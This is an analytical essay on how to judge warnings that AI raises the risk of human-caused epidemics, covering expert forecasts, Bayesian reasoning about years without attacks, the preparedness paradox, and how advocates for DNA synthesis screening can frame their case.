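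## If no AI-assisted attack comes, were the fears overblown?

Researchers can test whether a chatbot helps a beginner in the laboratory, but they can't run a trial to find out whether someone will cause a pandemic. Most people will judge warnings about that risk by what happens. If ten years pass without an AI-assisted attack, many will conclude that the fears were exaggerated, and they may be mistaken. Getting home safely after driving drunk doesn't show that the drive was safe, and the absence of an attack doesn't by itself show that a warning about a small chance of disaster was wrong. It will still look wrong to people who have forgotten that the stated chance was small. Whether the warning was wrong depends on how large a risk it claimed.

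### What the experts forecast

The most detailed figures come from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. Between December 2024 and February 2025, 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%. In one scenario, where an AI model could match the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's test of laboratory problems by early 2026, it rose to 1.5%.

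The specialists also thought that safeguards would remove most of the extra risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median specialist put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their models' safeguards harder to get round and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

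These numbers are informed guesses from a small group. *We don't know how concerned experts are*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the institute invited about 1,500 experts and only 46 finished, a response rate of 3%. The institute had told invitees to expect five to 15 hours of work. People who spend that much time on a survey about AI and epidemics may well be more worried about the subject than their colleagues.

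Estimates also varied widely in the institute's later survey about Active Site's trial, where the middle half spanned a factor of 200. Parry and colleagues report that the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results gave a median risk of 0.18%, which fell to 0.10% once they knew the outcome. That is some reason to prefer the lower estimates, but not a strong one, because the group is small and skill at predicting a laboratory trial may not carry over to predicting epidemics.

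Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, separately estimated the risk of a narrower danger, an epidemic that one person or a very small group causes deliberately. Righetti put the chance at 0.15% a year, rising to 1.0% if AI could coach many more people through both the laboratory work and the planning. The plausible range was 0.02% to 1.4% without such AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. These ranges overlap so much that someone could accept all of Righetti's reasoning and still not know whether the risk with AI would be higher than another person's estimate of the risk without it. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work reached somewhat lower figures with similar uncertainty. Righetti also co-wrote the institute's study, so Righetti's estimate is not a fully independent check on it.

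The 1.5% estimate was conditional on an AI model matching the virologists, which OpenAI's o3 did by April 2025. If the specialists had meant the estimate literally, later surveys should have found figures near 1.5%. But Parry and colleagues ran their survey after August 2025, and the median was still 0.3%. Many of the respondents may have been different people, and some may not have heard about o3. Experts may also have taken the test more seriously as a hypothetical than they did once a model had passed it and no epidemic had followed. Whatever the reason, 1.5% is better understood as what a worried specialist might say than as the field's settled view.

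### What would five quiet years show?

Suppose a listener is unsure whether the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic on that scale is 1.5%, as the warners say, or 0.3%, as the sceptics say. Five years then pass without one. The chance of that is about 98.5% (0.997⁵) if the sceptics are right and about 92.7% (0.985⁵) if the warners are right, so it was likely on either estimate.

What matters for the listener is how much better one side predicted it. Dividing 98.5 by 92.7 gives 1.06, so the quiet years favour the sceptics by a factor of only 1.06. A listener who began by giving the warners even odds of being right should now give them about 48.5%. Waiting longer helps less than one might hope:

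| Quiet years | Chance if the risk is 0.3% a year | Chance if the risk is 1.5% a year | Belief in the warners, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.5% | 92.7% | 48.5% |
| 20 | 94.2% | 73.9% | 44.0% |
| 50 | 86.1% | 47.0% | 35.3% |

The example assumes that the risk stays the same every year, which it won't if AI keeps improving. But it shows why even a whole career without an attack can't settle whether the fears were overblown. If five years pass without an attack, a listener who stops trusting the people who warned of one is making a very natural mistake.

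If such an epidemic happened within the five years, the listener's belief in the warners should shift much further, from 50% to about 83%. That would not prove them right about AI, because the epidemic might have started with a laboratory accident that involved no chatbot. The world might not find out for years, since scientists still argue about where COVID-19 came from.

The higher the probability a forecast gives to an attack, the more credibility it loses if none comes. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. If a sceptic had said 5%, five years without an attack would have cut an undecided listener's belief in the experts from 50% to about 34%. Whether those five years passed without an attack depends on whether one counts the chlorine that insurgents in Iraq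 released with truck bombs in 2006 and 2007.

A claim about a laboratory trial, by contrast, can be tested in weeks. The median forecast for Active Site's eight-week trial was that 27% of the novices with chatbots would complete the core tasks, which implies about 21 successes among 77 people, but only four succeeded. That result is roughly 260,000 times more likely if the true success rate is 5% than if it is 27%.

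Specific claims about present models can therefore damage a reputation soonest. Anyone who says that this year's chatbots let beginners make viruses may have to defend the claim within months, while a warning of a rare disaster probably won't be confirmed or refuted during the career of the person who gives it. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do by a given date fall in between, since researchers can check them without waiting for an attack. The period covered by Dario Amodei's 2023 forecast, for example, ended in July 2026.

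Advocates have an awkward incentive to avoid checkable claims, even though those are the useful ones. A cautious advocate could avoid ever being proved wrong by making only vague warnings about distant catastrophes, but the public would learn nothing from them.

### When prevention hides the danger

Quiet years are even harder to interpret if people acted on the warning. When prevention works, the harm never comes, so the danger looks as though it was never serious, an effect known as the *preparedness paradox*.

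The usual example is the Y2K computer problem. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might mistake 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments worldwide spent hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Communications of the ACM's *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice* lists a few failures, including cash machines that refused service and a video shop that charged a late fee of $91,250 for a tape its system recorded as borrowed in 1900. Slate recalls that people concluded the problem had been a ruse, although so few failures could just as easily have meant that the repairs had worked. The blog post *Averting Disaster* calls the symptoms of an overblown response and a successful one "exceedingly similar".

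People still dispute whether preparation prevented a Y2K disaster or the threat was exaggerated, and they would have hardly any evidence to argue from if every country had prepared equally. Sceptics point out that Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less to prepare and also had few problems. Defenders reply that these countries depended less on old computer systems and benefited from software that manufacturers had already corrected for customers elsewhere. Both points have some force. Programmers did find and fix real errors, but the countries that did little are decent evidence that some of the spending was unnecessary.

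The experts' forecasts show how strong the paradox could be for biosecurity. Suppose those warning about AI are right that it could push the annual risk well above 1%, and governments and companies respond with the safeguards that would bring it down to 0.4%. The chance of five years without an epidemic is then 98.0%. If the sceptics are right and the risk was always 0.3%, the chance is 98.5%. No one could tell these two cases apart by counting epidemics.

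Advocates can easily abuse this argument by taking credit for every year without an attack. To claim that prevention worked, they have to show that it was in place. Federal rules on DNA screening, for instance, can hardly explain why 2025 was quiet in the United States, because the requirement was in force for about a week at most. Voluntary screening by the larger suppliers might have helped, but advocates would need to show which orders it stopped.

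Prevention sometimes leaves evidence that outsiders can examine, such as refused orders, closed accounts or arrests. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes cases of this kind. In the chikungunya case, the company blocked a request for help with a grant application without knowing whether anyone intended to make a weapon. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who had read the report before publication, went well beyond Anthropic's claims when he called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Blocked requests show that a safeguard did something, but they can't show that it prevented an attack if nobody knows what the user wanted.

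### What would count against the warning?

The claim that AI raises the risk can be tested even if no attack comes, because it implies predictions about many things besides epidemics, and several of those could turn out to be wrong. A critic may reasonably ask whether any evidence could count against the warning if an attack would support it and a lack of attacks barely weakens it, since a warning that fits every possible result is uninformative.

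Laboratory trials are the most direct test. Parry and colleagues asked their respondents in advance how repeats of Active Site's trial with newer models would change their estimates of the yearly risk. The median estimate would be 1.3% if half the people with chatbots completed the core tasks, and 0.3% if only 5% did. So the respondents had said in advance that they would lower their estimates if chatbots helped little, and their median did drop slightly when the results of the actual trial were lower than they had expected.

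The experts' estimate didn't fall far, and another null result would leave their view of the total risk about where it started, because much of that risk comes from laboratory accidents and from people who don't need a chatbot. But repeated null results would be strong evidence against the increase in risk that the warners expect from AI, especially if the trials included trained biologists and were large enough to detect a doubling of the success rate.

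Open models without safeguards would provide another test, much as the unprepared countries did for Y2K. Suppose such models became as good at biology as the best closed ones and stayed freely available for many years, and investigators found no sign that they had helped attackers. People who had warned of an attack could not then credit the AI companies' safeguards. They could still credit DNA screening, which is one reason to keep records of what it stops.

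Failed attempts may be the most informative thing to count, because they should be much more common than disasters. Suppose both sides agree that there are 20 serious attempts for every epidemic, a figure invented for illustration. The warners would then expect roughly a 30% chance of an attempt each year, and the sceptics about 6%. Five years without an attempt would have a probability of 17% on the warners' view and 73% on the sceptics', so an undecided listener's confidence that the warners are right should drop from 50% to about 19%. Five years without an epidemic would lower it by only 1.5 percentage points.

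This works only if somebody would notice the attempts. Police may miss someone who tries in a garage and gives up, and governments may keep what they find secret. Anyone who warns of attacks and appeals to undetected plots should therefore say what share of plots they think go undetected, before years pass without an attack.

### The cost of false reassurance

Sceptics can be wrong too, and a mistaken reassurance can do more harm than a mistaken alarm because people may stop taking precautions. In 1990, for example, during Britain's epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his small daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras to show that beef was safe. In March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. An official inquiry under Lord Phillips reported in 2000 that the government had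 not lied, since it had believed the risk was remote. It also concluded that the campaign of reassurance had been a mistake and had damaged public confidence in what the government said about risk.

The ministers had been trying to prevent an overreaction. People who worry about hype in biosecurity have a similar, respectable motive, but it can tempt them to turn "we found no effect" into "there is no danger". RAND's January 2024 newsletter did this, and by December 2025 other RAND researchers were arguing nearly the opposite. The later paper concerned newer models, but a reader who missed that might have stopped listening to RAND.

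The specialists in the institute's study also erred in the reassuring direction. Most did not expect AI to match the top virologists on SecureBio's test until after 2030, but it did so about two months after the survey closed. A government that had planned its safeguards around that forecast would have been at least five years late. The specialists were interested enough in the subject to spend hours on the survey, and many worked on biosecurity, so ignorance of biology or a wish to play down the danger can't explain the mistake. In the institute's later survey, about Active Site's trial, most respondents erred in the opposite direction, expecting chatbots to help novices in the laboratory more than the chatbots actually did.

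People who offer reassurance can be attacked for it even when they turn out to be right. The technology journalist Robert X. Cringely made a television programme in 1999 that played down Y2K. In *Remembering Y2K* (2009) he recalls receiving almost 3,000 emails in the first week, most of them hostile. Some viewers predicted that his reassurances were false and would kill hundreds of people, and a few thought he deserved to die, but nothing much happened on 1 January.

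Reassurances about AI go out of date quickly because the models change. Peppin and colleagues partly guarded against this by limiting their 2024 judgement to the models of the time, and Anthropic did something similar in 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, "were well below the threshold" for giving a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research. For its current models, Anthropic said, "we cannot make that same assurance". Newer models do not make the earlier assurance false, because it covered only particular models. But Anthropic had put weaker safeguards on those older models partly because it trusted that judgement, and the biological cases in its September report all involved models outside its newest and most heavily protected class.

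## How can the case be made without depending on uplift claims?

Some supporters of gene synthesis screening have given AI as the main reason for checking DNA orders, some have given it as one reason among several, and others haven't mentioned it. Suppliers would have much the same duties in each case, but a new trial or a new government taking over AI policy affects some of these arguments more than others.

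Screening is probably an *AI-neutral measure*, a defence worth having whether or not AI raises the risk. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that without AI there is a 0.1% chance each year of a human-caused epidemic that does $1 trillion of damage. If screening stopped one such epidemic in ten, it would save an average of $100 million a year (0.001 × 0.1 × $1 trillion). If AI tripled the risk, it would save $300 million. A programme that cost $50 million a year would be worthwhile either way, but the case for one that cost $200 million would depend on AI raising the risk.

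### Three arguments for the same rule

| Role of AI in the argument | Next trial finds no uplift | Next trial finds large uplift | AI policy changes hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason | The case loses its main support | The case is very strong, but legislators may prefer limits on AI models | A rule inside an AI policy can fall with it |
| One reason among several | The case stands but is less urgent | The case becomes stronger and more urgent | A rule with a separate legal basis survives |
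| Not mentioned | Nothing changes | The case stands but looks out of date | Nothing changes |

The Biden White House led with AI when it introduced its screening framework in 2024, as did Senator Ossoff in a June 2026 letter on "biosafety risks associated with artificial intelligence" (Office of Senator Ossoff). Leading with AI gets the attention of people who have never thought about DNA suppliers. But after a null result, an opponent can ask why laboratories should pay for protection against a danger that researchers looked for and did not find. Even a trial that found large uplift might help less than advocates expect, because a legislator who thinks chatbots are the problem may want to restrict chatbots first.

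A change of government is the greater danger, as the fate of President Biden's AI order showed. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, an article about a shared screening tool, had welcomed the order as "a strong incentive for screening". This was reasonable at the time, since no other available measure would have done as much. But Melissa Hopkins and Ishan Mehta of Johns Hopkins University point out that when President Trump withdrew the order, the framework's own standing came into question.

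The open letter of June 2026, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, is the best example of making the case without relying on uplift claims. Its signatories call the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and write that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". They also give reasons unrelated to chatbots, noting that scientists published methods for rebuilding viruses from DNA more than two decades ago and that records of orders would help investigators trace a threat that got past screening.

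The letter's signers had already called the evidence mixed, so another null result would do little to embarrass them, but it would weaken their case for haste. They ask Congress to act "this session" because the technology is changing fast, and most of that argument is about AI. A legislator could accept everything else in the letter and still decide to wait a year.

This wording also attracted people who disagree about much else. Nancy Connell, who told Politico in 2023 that her superiors had pressed researchers to focus on global catastrophes to win grants, signed the letter alongside the heads of the AI companies. But careful wording can get lost when others repeat it, as happened in *Fortune*'s headline about the letter.

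The third approach can draw on security gaps that would exist even without chatbots. Hopkins and Mehta recall that in 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the order properly. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* includes an estimate that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens receives no federal money, so a rule tied to federal grants misses it.

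However, this argument was available for years without producing a binding rule. Hopkins and Mehta count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 since 2022. AI accounts for some of the increase, but it is hard to say how much. Only four of the 18 have AI in their titles, although others discuss it. Two of the first three of these came out before ChatGPT and were about the bioeconomy and biodefence in general. COVID-19 had also already made legislators more interested in disease. The count includes letters, reports and bills that never passed.

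For screening, the second approach looks best in public debate and the third in the text of a law. Advocates can mention AI when explaining why Congress should act, while the statute regulates DNA orders and has no provisions on chatbots. The Cotton and Klobuchar bill already works this way.

### How much should advocates say about AI?

David Manheim and Steph Batalis make the simplest case for saying less about AI, which is that they think the most useful defences have little to do with it. When nobody in the United States had to screen DNA orders, Batalis told Transformer that an attacker might not need AI to get round screening, because the order might not be screened at all.

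Manheim still takes the risk from AI seriously. He finds it "very, very worrying" that nobody knows how far away a custom-made pandemic virus is, and he would keep data on the microbiology of infectious diseases out of AI training altogether. His point is about which defences to build, so someone could agree with him and still think AI is the reason to build them this year.

Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is much more insistent about AI. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that some people who work on AI safety dismiss biological weapons as trivial beside the danger of AI escaping human control. He said others suspect that researchers talk about these weapons only because governments already fear them. The interview's headings call such dismissal "a huge mistake". Moulange said of his own concern, "I'm not making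 it up," though he admitted that a familiar threat makes it easier to talk to officials.

Another null result like Active Site's would weaken his view less than it would weaken most others. He said that studies had mostly not found much uplift for novices, and that there were clearer signs of it among people with PhDs. In 2024 he and his colleagues had predicted that people in the middle would gain most, because beginners would fail even with help and the most capable groups could already do terrible things without it. A large trial that found no benefit for trained biologists would be much harder for him to explain.

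Moulange was less careful with one number. He put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1% to 2%, and said that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had reached a similar figure. But their 1.5% was a conditional estimate for 2028, and it covered any large human-caused epidemic, with or without AI. A listener who heard only "1% to 2%" would overestimate how worried the experts were and how much they agreed about AI.

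He also warned that crude arguments put off government specialists who have studied weapons programmes for decades and whose help the field needs. This is his impression, but he has no obvious reason to exaggerate it, since he wants those specialists to worry more about AI.

In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a colleague of Moulange's, object to a different part of the usual story. They argue that companies and their advisers concentrate too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist", leaving states, organised groups, chemical weapons and explosives without enough attention. We can learn little about sarin from a test about viruses, because making sarin involves entirely different steps.

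If the public knows only the story of the lone attacker with a virus, a trial that finds no effect among novices will seem to refute the whole concern. A broader account would be less vulnerable to such a result, and part of it concerns events that have already happened. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) mentions Islamic State members who consulted AI about making bombs, and the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025, which police described as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. These cases show that violent people consult chatbots, but not that the chatbots told them anything they couldn't have found with a search engine, and they are very weak evidence about viruses.

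Hersman and Nelson also do not want people to say less about AI. They open with Rocco Casagrande's box of test tubes and write that it showed officials how quickly AI had "collapsed the barriers" to devastating biological weapons. The demonstration could not show nearly that much. Citing more threats makes the case for biosecurity less dependent on any one of them, but each still needs its own evidence.

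Other advocates think the current attention is too valuable to waste. Hopkins and Mehta use the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that governments act when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics come together. They think this has happened for screening, and that AI helped people see the problem. The signatories of the open letter call their agreement "a rare moment". In December 2025 a House subcommittee held a hearing called *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, which it might not have done for DNA suppliers alone. The subcommittee's chairman, John Joyce, said the government must keep assessing whether its safeguards were adequate (House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025)).

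This kind of attention may not last. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), Yong-Bee Lim links excitement about new technologies to "feast-and-famine cycles" and wants steady work in areas such as disease surveillance to continue through them. Advocates who value the attention therefore have good reason to get a law passed while it lasts, and to write one that will still make sense if interest in AI fades.

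### Habits that make warnings more credible

Whichever approach advocates choose, they can easily make their claims about AI less likely to embarrass them by saying which models the claims are about. Active Site put "Mid-2025" in the title of its paper, and in April 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security described "present risks" as low while warning about future models. At a Federation of American Scientists meeting in June 2025, one participant noted that the research shaping policy that year had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022. But a background paper in the federation's own report, published in January 2026, describes RAND's exercise as a test of "today's LLMs", although RAND had used models from the summer of 2023.

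News stories can leave out dates, as Reuters did in the second sentence of its story on Dario Amodei's testimony, but a date is harder to leave out when it is in a title.

Advocates should also say who gets help from AI and with what. Righetti does this well in the report on lone attackers and very small groups, which sets out three technical barriers they face and what an AI model would have to do to erode each. Righetti also says that anthrax and state programmes need separate analysis.

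The results of 2025 and 2026 strongly support this habit. Active Site's trial appears to contradict the claim that "AI helps people make biological weapons", while the desk-based tests appear to support it. The claim that "AI helps biologists write better laboratory plans" fits all the evidence so far. BioWatch, an American programme that tries to detect biological attacks on cities, shows what happens when people cannot tell what an alarm means. Natural microbes often set off its detectors, and the federation writes that these false positives undermined trust in the system and made it harder to respond quickly. The microbes were usually real, and so is a chatbot's worrying answer, but neither means that an attack is under way.

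Forecasts are most useful when people write them down before the results are in, as the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents did for Active Site's trial. The written forecasts showed how badly most of them had misjudged the novices, and made it hard for anyone to claim afterwards that they had expected a null result. Publishing the forecasts while a trial is running would be even better, because outsiders could check that nobody had changed them.

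Giving probabilities may help too, as it did in the experiment on icy roads. But nobody has shown that senators react the same way to a 0.3% chance of an epidemic, and some may take that to mean almost zero. Advocates who give the probability should therefore also say how much damage such an epidemic would do.

Null results should be summarized plainly as well as published. RAND's January 2024 newsletter made a null result sound like proof of safety. Active Site did better by giving its main result first and the more suggestive details afterward. A plain summary should include how large an effect the study could have missed. It should also be as easy to find as the announcement of a positive result would have been, because readers who hear only about the alarming studies will get a distorted picture even if every study is accurate.

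Independent evaluators are useful because AI companies have a stake in how dangerous their models look. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, led OpenAI to supply a safer version. But independent evaluators can have interests too. SecureBio has its own cause, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, helped pay for the federation's report. Evaluators should disclose such interests, which WHO failed to do for its influenza advisers in 2009.

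Some details are too dangerous to publish. Participants at the federation's meeting suggested releasing the main findings to everyone and sharing sensitive details only with selected people. That is sensible as long as the public part includes enough detail for outsiders to judge the result, which Amodei's 2023 testimony lacked.

Public corrections improve the evidence, whether or not they protect a reputation. When researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined Active Site's notebooks, for instance, their findings changed the best explanation of why the novices had failed. If critics had found the mistakes in the original analysis first, they might have used them to discredit the whole trial.

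### Would it be honest to leave AI out?

An advocate who never mentions AI won't lose credibility if the next study finds no uplift, but may be misleading people. If the risk is rising, legislators need to know, because it affects how soon they should act and how strict the rules should be. After an AI-assisted attack, an inquiry would ask who had known about the danger. Specialists who had kept quiet to protect their reputations would look negligent, and that could damage biosecurity much more than a failed forecast would.

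Leaving AI out of the case could also produce worse rules. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that screening orders against a list of known dangers will probably miss AI-designed agents over time. A law that required only this kind of screening could become useless even if suppliers complied with it. NTI wants Congress to let NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences, which is hard to justify without mentioning AI.

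Disease surveillance has a similar problem. Mauroni quotes Junaid Nabi, a scientist at RAND's school of public policy, who argues that systems built to spot natural variants cannot detect AI-designed sequences unlike any known organism. Moulange favours testing sewage for any unfamiliar genetic material, which would help against both natural variants and AI-designed sequences. So even a defence that is worth having regardless of AI can need a different design because of it.

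Some experts are already giving advice without knowing the newer evidence. Moulange says he still meets security specialists who call tacit knowledge an insurmountable barrier and have never heard of SecureBio's virology test. He may be giving too much weight to a written test, since Active Site's novices had access to similar models and still mostly failed. But officials should hear about both results, and they won't if their advisers have decided that AI is too risky to mention.

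This objection is convincing against keeping quiet about AI altogether, but weaker against leaving AI out of a particular law. The treaty against biological weapons does not mention AI either. Lalitha Sundaram of the University of Cambridge explains that it bans weapons based on their purpose, whether or not someone used AI to develop them. She adds that the treaty still needs ways to keep up with new technology. Similarly, a screening law can leave AI out of its text while the agency that enforces it tests for AI-designed sequences and reports its findings to Congress.

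People who talk only about AI would also look negligent after some attacks. The next attacker could be a trained biologist who never used a chatbot, like the main suspect in the anthrax letters. Investigators would then ask why so many warnings had been about novices with chatbots, when specialists had known for decades that a trained person could order dangerous DNA.

An advocate for screening could tell a legislator that trained people can already buy dangerous DNA from suppliers that don't screen, and that this alone justifies a law. They could add that AI may increase the number of people able to use such DNA. Chatbots from mid-2025 gave beginners no clear advantage in the laboratory. A 2026 model helped biologists write better plans, but none of the plans would have worked. If the next trial finds large uplift, the advocate will have to revise the claim about AI, but the reason for the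 law will stay the same.
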